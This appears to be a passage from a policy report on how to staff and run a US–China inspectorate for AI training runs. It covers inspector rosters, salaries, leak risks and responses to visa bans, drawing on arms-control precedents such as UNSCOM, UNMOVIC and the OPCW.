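Some bans were not caused by a breakdown in relations. Congress excluded citizens of a few states in advance, and Iran kept Americans out under the 2015 nuclear deal, when the two governments were getting on unusually well. These bans did little damage because the inspectorate knew about them early enough to plan around them.

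The sample is small and probably biased towards dramatic cases, because a government that quietly lets a visa application lapse leaves little for historians to find. Still, it suggests that a visa rule might restrain a host that is testing how much it can get away with, but won't stop a government that has decided to leave.

### Neutral inspectors convinced outsiders more easily than rivals

In Korea, each side picked its own neutrals, and neither trusted the other's choices. The Obama administration accepted third-country inspectors in Iran, but the next administration abandoned the nuclear deal. These cases fit the idea that neutral staff add credibility only if both sides accept their neutrality.

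Neutral inspectors can evidently persuade governments outside a dispute without persuading both governments in it. OPCW member states acted on the findings of a team that Russia and Syria had rejected. UNMOVIC's results left most of the Security Council unconvinced that war was necessary, but the United States went to war anyway.

UNMOVIC argued that an inspectorate must be completely independent and be seen to be so. It said UNSCOM's close ties to a few governments had made it look compromised. UNMOVIC was judging its predecessor, however, and its own independence did not save it. Its first lesson was that the Security Council's permanent members need to be united, because Iraq had exploited every division among them. An American-Chinese inspectorate would have no Council above it and would have to rely on reciprocity.

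Mutual inspection worked for decades between Washington and Moscow and still works between Argentina and Brazil. But it is not enough by itself. Both sides in Korea were also subject to inspection, and the northern side found it could cheat while the commission, whose votes were tied, did nothing.

### A roster for thirty sites

All the numbers in this plan are assumptions, which readers can change to recalculate the results. The agreement covers thirty sites, fifteen in the United States and fifteen in China. Each site has a permanent team of nine: three Americans, three Chinese and three third-country nationals, all employed directly by the inspectorate.

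Thirty teams of nine need 270 people. Adding 50% for leave and training makes 405, or 135 from each of the three groups. If governments refuse a fifth of the candidates, the inspectorate has to propose 169 people per group (135 ÷ 0.8, rounded up), or 507 altogether. If each of the two governments independently refused a fifth of all candidates, both would accept only 64%, and the inspectorate would have to propose 633. If they refused half of all candidates between them, it would have to propose 810.

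Some of those refusals could do less harm than calculated, because an American whom Beijing rejects could still work at American sites. But the inspectorate would then have to find another American for China, and its most experienced Americans might all end up working at home.

The total of 405 is large but not unprecedented. ABACC had 98 inspectors in 2025, and START I allowed each side to list 400 visiting inspectors, most of whom would not have been inspecting on any given day. Under a seven-year limit like the OPCW's, about 58 of the 405 would leave each year, and the inspectorate would have to propose about 73 candidates to replace them.

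Finding enough skilled people is the harder problem. Suppose each site needs three people who can judge training code, one from each national group on the team. With the same allowance for leave and training, the inspectorate needs 135 of these code readers, including 45 from third countries. At a refusal rate of one fifth, it would need 57 third-country candidates who understand how the largest models are trained and are willing to leave their jobs. The rest of the third-country staff could be technicians.

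Nine people are also too few to keep one member of each group at the gate day and night. That would take 504 hours a week, or 56 hours each. Spreading those hours over all the staff, including the reserve, lowers the average to about 37, but then nobody has time for leave, training or reading code, so cameras would have to cover most nights.

The salary bill would depend on how many people earned an engineer's pay:

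| Assumed annual pay | Salary bill for 405 people |
|---|---|
| $110,000 for everyone | $44.6 million |
| $500,000 for everyone | $202.5 million |
| $500,000 for 135 code readers, $110,000 for the other 270 | $97.2 million |

The lower salary, $110,000, is within the range the IAEA and the OPCW pay, and the higher one, $500,000, is at the bottom of the range for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. Paying two rates costs less than half as much as paying everyone the higher salary, though a technician might resent a colleague who earns four and a half times as much. The inspectorate could withhold $100,000 a year as a bond against joining an AI company only from staff on the higher salary, since someone on $110,000 would have $10,000 left to live on.

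These figures leave out travel, equipment, interpreters and headquarters. Headquarters could be expensive because it would need analysts to compare the logs from thirty sites. A company could split a forbidden training run among several of them. According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's small staff were so busy preparing inspections that they had little time to study what they brought back, so UNMOVIC created a separate division for analysis.

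The budget should also account for inspectors who secretly work for a government. At the rate that remained after screening in the earlier example, there would be about nine among the 405.

### Why one nationality rule may not suit both tasks

At a Chinese site, the rival's citizens are Americans. The inspectorate could send nine Americans, nine third-country nationals, or the mixed team with three from each group.

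For counting chips, the choice of team makes only a modest difference. A count is easy to repeat, and cameras, serial numbers and sales records can expose a false one, so Washington does not have to trust the person who made it. Third countries also have plenty of technicians, so an all-third-country team is practical and probably the least troublesome choice. A mixed team would do nearly as well, and would put an American on site if Washington insisted on one. A team of nine Americans would give Washington little extra assurance and would make Beijing more suspicious.

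Training code is different because another inspector can't easily check a colleague's judgement of it without reading the same code, so Washington would have to trust the inspector who reads it.

Mixing nationalities does little to protect the Chinese company's methods. Suppose every member of the team reads the code, and the chance of passing a valuable method to an American company or agency is either 50% or 20% for each American, 5% for each third-country national, and zero for the Chinese inspectors. These percentages are also assumed. The table shows the chance that at least one person passes it on in each case.

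| Who reads the code | If each American has a 50% chance | If each American has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Americans | 99.8% | 87% |
| Three Americans, three Chinese, three third-country nationals | 89% | 56% |
| Nine third-country nationals | 37% | 37% |
| One American and one third-country national | 52.5% | 24% |
| One third-country national | 5% | 5% |

For the mixed team in the first column, the chance that all three Americans keep quiet is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The chance that all three third-country nationals do is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the chance that the method stays secret is about 11%. This calculation treats each person's decision as separate, which understates the risk of large teams in one way and overstates it in another. A government that debriefs one of its citizens will probably debrief all of them, so the second and third Americans may add less risk than the table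 implies, though the first may already have added most of it.

Reducing the number of readers therefore protects the company more than changing the mix of nationalities. Two people, an American and a third-country national, are less likely to leak a method than the full mixed team on either assumption, and they still give Washington a witness it trusts. If both say the code is legal, Washington has good reason to believe them. If they disagree, the inspectorate could ask for another pair, but two more people would then see the code.

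Beijing might prefer a single third-country reader, and that could be enough for most training runs. Washington could save its right to send an American for the largest runs, or for a random few that the company could not predict. The choice depends on whether each government fears a missed violation more than a stolen method, and the answer may well differ between its own sites and the other's.

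Including the host's citizens in the mixed team looks wasteful. Chinese inspectors at a Chinese site add little to Washington's confidence, and ABACC uses Argentines to inspect Brazil and Brazilians to inspect Argentina. Leaving out the host's citizens would reduce the posts from 270 to 180 and the roster from 405 to 270. However, a Chinese inspector can explain an ambiguous message between Chinese engineers, and she would still be there if Beijing sent the Americans home.

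### If a host stops issuing visas

Suppose Beijing, after some unrelated crisis, denies visas to every American on the roster and cancels those it has already issued. The calculation would be the same if Washington did this to the Chinese inspectors.

| Team at each Chinese site | People left | Counting chips | Reading training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Six | Continues, with third-country witnesses | Washington depends on one third-country reader per site |
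| All American | None | Stops, apart from any cameras still working and satellites | Stops |
| All third-country | Nine | Continues | Continues as well as it did before |

Fifteen Chinese sites would lose three Americans each, leaving 45 empty posts in the mixed teams. The inspectorate has 135 third-country nationals, of whom 90 are at work and 45 are on leave or in training. It could fill every empty post by recalling those 45, but only for a few weeks, and most of them would be unable to judge code.

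An inspectorate that carried on with its remaining inspectors after a state excluded one nationality would be accepting what Richard Butler refused in Iraq in 1997. Butler announced at the United Nations that he had suspended UNSCOM's operations the same day Iraq demanded the removal of the Americans. Iraq answered that it would welcome other personnel and that he would be responsible if he withdrew the monitors (United Nations). When a reporter asked how quickly Iraq could now arm its weapons, Butler said he did not know, "because we can't see any more" (United Nations).

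Refusing to compromise worked that time. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq reached an agreement with Russia on 20 November to take back the full staff, and that inspections resumed two days later. But Iraq had a sympathetic great power to help it back down, and it is hard to think who could do the same for China or the United States. Leaving a country without inspectors also carries a risk. UNMOVIC found that once monitoring was fully established, Iraq worked on banned missiles only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were there.

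Washington and Beijing could settle inspectors' travel before a dispute arises, starting by issuing visas to everyone on the accepted list, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. A hostile host would then have to cancel visas openly, on a known date, instead of quietly stalling applications. The Convention also obliges member states along the route to let inspectors through, which would have addressed part of Russia's complaint about closed airspace. A treaty between two countries can't bind the states in between, so the inspectorate would need direct flights.

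The agreement would also have to define a ban. It might define one as a fourteen-day period in which fewer than two of the rival's three inspectors can enter any site, though both the fourteen days and the threshold of two are again assumptions. The host could still remove a named inspector at once, as it would need to if it caught a spy, provided it admitted a replacement from the accepted list.

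Once a ban began, third-country staff would keep counting chips and reading compute logs. Companies in the host state could not start any new training run that required a code check until the rival's code readers returned. The other government could deny an equal number of visas but could not bar the third-country inspectors. If nothing had changed after sixty days, either side could suspend the remaining inspections.

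This rule would mostly hurt the government that cancelled the visas, whereas Butler's also left the governments that wanted to know what Iraq was doing unable to see it. The third-country inspectors could tell from the logs whether large training runs had stopped, as long as the host gave them genuine logs. A government with no new runs planned might still accept a few idle weeks to get rid of the other side's experts, so the halt should continue for some time after it restores the visas, perhaps for as long as the ban lasted. No version of the rule would bind a government that wanted to end the agreement.

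Even then, some cooperation may survive if it rests on a separate agreement. When the US State Department announced the visa ban in 2023, it was also withholding data on American nuclear forces and most of the notices that New START required. But it continued to warn Moscow of missile launches under a 1988 agreement, and Russia said it would do the same, as Bugos reports. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is already separate from any inspections, and the two governments would be wise to keep it that way.
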